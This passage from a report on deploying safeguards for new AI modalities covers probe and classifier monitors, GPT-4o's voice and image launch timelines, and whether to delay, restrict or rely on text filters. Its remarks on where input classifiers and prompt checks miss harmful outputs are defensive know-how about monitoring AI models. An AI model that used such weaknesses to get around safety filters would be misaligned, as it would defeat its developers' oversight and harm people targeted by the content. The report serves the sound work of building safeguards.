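The second check should also work differently from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks. Their final system averages the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, so the second score doesn't replace the first. A developer using two fine-tuned image classifiers that both rely on suspicious wording would gain much less from the second.

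### Lead times

GPT-4o is one of the few models with a dated record of how long new modalities took to reach users. OpenAI gave outside testers access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. In the third of four test phases, the model could produce images as well as speech and text. OpenAI launched image generation with GPT-4o in March 2025, at least nine months after outside testers first tried it.

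OpenAI released speech faster. It began a limited release of Advanced Voice Mode at the end of July 2024, about a month after the outside tests ended, and extended it to paying users generally in late September, almost seven months after testing began.

Safety was only one reason for these gaps. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it said it still had to work on technical infrastructure, usability and safety before releasing the other modalities. In June it postponed the limited voice release by a month, saying it was improving the user experience and its capacity to serve millions of people in real time, as well as the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content. The nine-month gap for images is therefore not a reliable estimate of how long image safeguards take to build. A developer planning a similar launch might allow two to four months for outside testing and fixes, and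 more if it starts without a policy or a classifier.

Much of the work can start before the model exists.

| Work | Before the model exists | With the model's real outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Rules for uploads and generated media | Rules for behavior nobody expected |
| Tests | Text requests turned into speech or pictures, recordings of many accents | Live conversations, prompts aimed at the model's own weaknesses |
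| Input classifier | Training and first threshold | Adjustment to real traffic |
| Output classifier | General version trained on other generators' media | Final training and measured recall |
| Refusals | Examples of what to decline | The training itself and paired tests |

Some of the work on GPT-4o's voice classifier could be done in advance, and some had to wait for the model. OpenAI tested the classifier on other preset voices, on recordings of people, and on clips in which GPT-4o had unintentionally imitated the user's voice. A developer can gather the first two kinds in advance, but the third exists only once the model has made the mistake, and OpenAI might not have known to look for it before the tests. Outside testers' findings also led OpenAI to create several of its measured tests, so the last part of the work could hardly have started sooner.

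OpenAI could reuse its text safety tests and moderation classifier for input. It also checked whether the model's refusals varied across 27 English-speaking voices from many countries, and found that they didn't.

### Delay, restricted launch or text filters alone

A developer whose model is ready before its safeguards can delay the new modality, launch it with restrictions, or launch it with the existing text filters.

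Text filters alone can be enough when the model gains a new input but still replies in text, and when the most serious harms require long answers. Even then, the developer should first run a paired test to measure how often the model itself refuses. For generated pictures, video or voices, text filters miss too much, as the prompt check's failures on Images 2.0 showed.

A restricted launch works best when the developer can leave out the dangerous part entirely. OpenAI did this when it instructed the early voice mode not to sing, and when it kept most uploads of real people out of Sora 2 for its first six months. Leaving a feature out costs almost nothing to enforce, and there is no misuse of it for a filter to miss. The Grok case showed that limiting a feature to paying users is a much weaker restriction, because subscribers can still make the same harmful pictures.

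A small release also gives a developer the ordinary traffic it needs to set thresholds. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent to within a tenth of its value takes about 76,000 harmless pictures, which 10,000 users sending five pictures a day each would supply in two days. Measuring 90 percent recall to within two percentage points takes about 860 harmful pictures. If one picture in 10,000 is harmful, the same users would take nearly six months to send 860, and reviewers would still have to find them among millions of others. The developer can therefore measure the false-positive rate during a small release, but it needs a prepared test set to measure recall.

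Delay is the better choice when a single failure does serious damage and no simple restriction separates harmful from harmless use. It costs revenue, and some users will go to a competitor whose safeguards may be worse. But the delay can be short if the policy, tests and general classifier are ready. X added technical restrictions to Grok's photo editing 16 days after launching it. If building the restrictions took about two weeks, xAI could have prevented many of the sexualized images by delaying the launch until mid-January.
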